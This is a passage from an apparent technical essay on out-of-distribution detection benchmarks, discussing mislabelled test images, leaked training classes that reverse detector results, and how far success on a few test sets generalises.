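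If a share p of the supposed outliers are really ID and look just like ordinary ID images, even a perfect detector gets imperfect scores. When it accepts 95% of ID images and no real outliers, its measured FPR@95 is 0.95p and its measured AUROC is 1 − p/2.

| Test set | ID images found | FPR@95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3 |
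| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 71.5 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 79.2 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 97.6 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8 |

SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5*. If that version has the same contamination, part of the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results comes from wrong labels.

A detector can beat these limits by rejecting images that contain ID objects. SynOOD, the detector trained on edited photographs, accepted only 12.1% of its Places images. If these came from the same selection, it must have rejected at least four fifths of the images containing an ID object. Rejecting those images improves the benchmark score but makes the detector less useful to someone who wants the objects recognized.

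Bitterwolf and colleagues also show that contamination penalizes better classifiers. A vision transformer confidently recognized a pole beside a desert road, which the benchmark recorded as an error because it treated the picture as OOD. The weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and got credit for rejecting the picture. Removing the ID images lowered measured FPR@95 more for some detectors than for others. On Species, it fell by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector and 25.6 for the maximum softmax probability.

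Their definition is also open to dispute. It counts a photograph of an unfamiliar bat as ID if there are oranges in the background, although a user looking for unknown animals would count it as OOD. Their test set, NINCO, avoids this problem by including only images that contain no ID object. It has 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. Both *OpenOOD v1.5* and the 2026 comparison use it in their near-OOD tests.

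#### A trained class among the outliers

Balachandran traced a worse-than-chance result to a different labelling error. With memos as the outliers, a single-Gaussian Mahalanobis detector fitted to the 77-number summaries of ID documents had an AUROC of 0.326, while a linear classifier trained with OOD labels scored 1.000. But the network had trained on memos, and the data used to fit the Gaussian still included them. The detector correctly ranked memos as familiar, but this counted as failure because the benchmark labelled them as outliers.

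Balachandran then removed memos from the training data and retrained the networks, and the AUROC rose to 0.911. The experiment held out four document classes in turn, with five training runs for each, and the three classes other than memos had AUROCs from 0.818 to 0.891. Balachandran repeated the procedure on newsgroup posts with another 15 networks.

Retraining changes both the network's features and the data used to fit the Gaussian. To separate these effects, Balachandran used networks trained on CIFAR images and removed the supposed OOD class only from the data used to fit the detectors. In 20 comparisons, the better of two detectors had AUROCs from 0.25 to 0.78 with the class included and from 0.81 to 1.00 with it removed. The networks were the same in both conditions, so the fitting data caused the change. The comparisons involve only four networks and are not independent.

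The paper proposes a warning sign for such leaks: a classifier with OOD labels has an AUROC of at least 0.95, while the best detector without them stays below 0.65. This sign flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and one of 32 clean settings. Among 24 standard pairs of image datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard but has no leak. The study shows how one wrong domain label can reverse a result, but it gives no evidence that common benchmarks contain this error. The faulty split comes from an earlier audit by Balachandran; the paper that introduced the underlying detection method had kept its OOD class out of training.

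### Evidence from many test sets

Someone who relies on benchmarks can reply that we don't need this much certainty. If a detector works on plants, textures, house numbers and scenes, it will probably work on the next kind of outlier. We accept this sort of inference elsewhere, and no engineer can test every possible input.

Benchmark test sets are not a random sample of the kinds of outlier a product will meet. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that they could not choose NINCO's classes at random, because nobody can sample from all the concepts that might turn up in use. Researchers also reuse the same few collections, so a detector may pass because it was selected on those sets. If the sets were a random sample, ordinary statistics would limit how often the detector could fail. After it passed on all of eight sets, we could be 95% confident that it fails on at most 31% of kinds. Lowering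 that limit to 5% would take 59 sets without a failure.

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, used a generative model to search for plausible outliers that a detector most confidently accepted as ID, instead of averaging results over fixed sets. This exposed weaknesses in leading detectors that earlier tests had missed. Such a search shows that failures exist, but does not measure how often they would occur in a product.

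The reply is still partly right. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, even the maximum softmax probability has an average AUROC of at least 76 on near-OOD and far-OOD sets for all four ID datasets. This is good evidence that a trained classifier produces unusual outputs for many photographs from outside its training classes, so such a detector is a sensible starting point for a product that handles similar photographs. But the evidence comes from labelled outliers, which add information about p_out that the training data lacked, and it becomes weaker as the product's outliers differ more from the benchmark's.

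A developer can improve on a public benchmark by collecting faults and unfamiliar inputs from the product's own field trials, keeping some kinds out of tuning, and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs. The developer should report the worst result as well as the average, because a high average over common outliers can hide a rare kind that the detector nearly always accepts.
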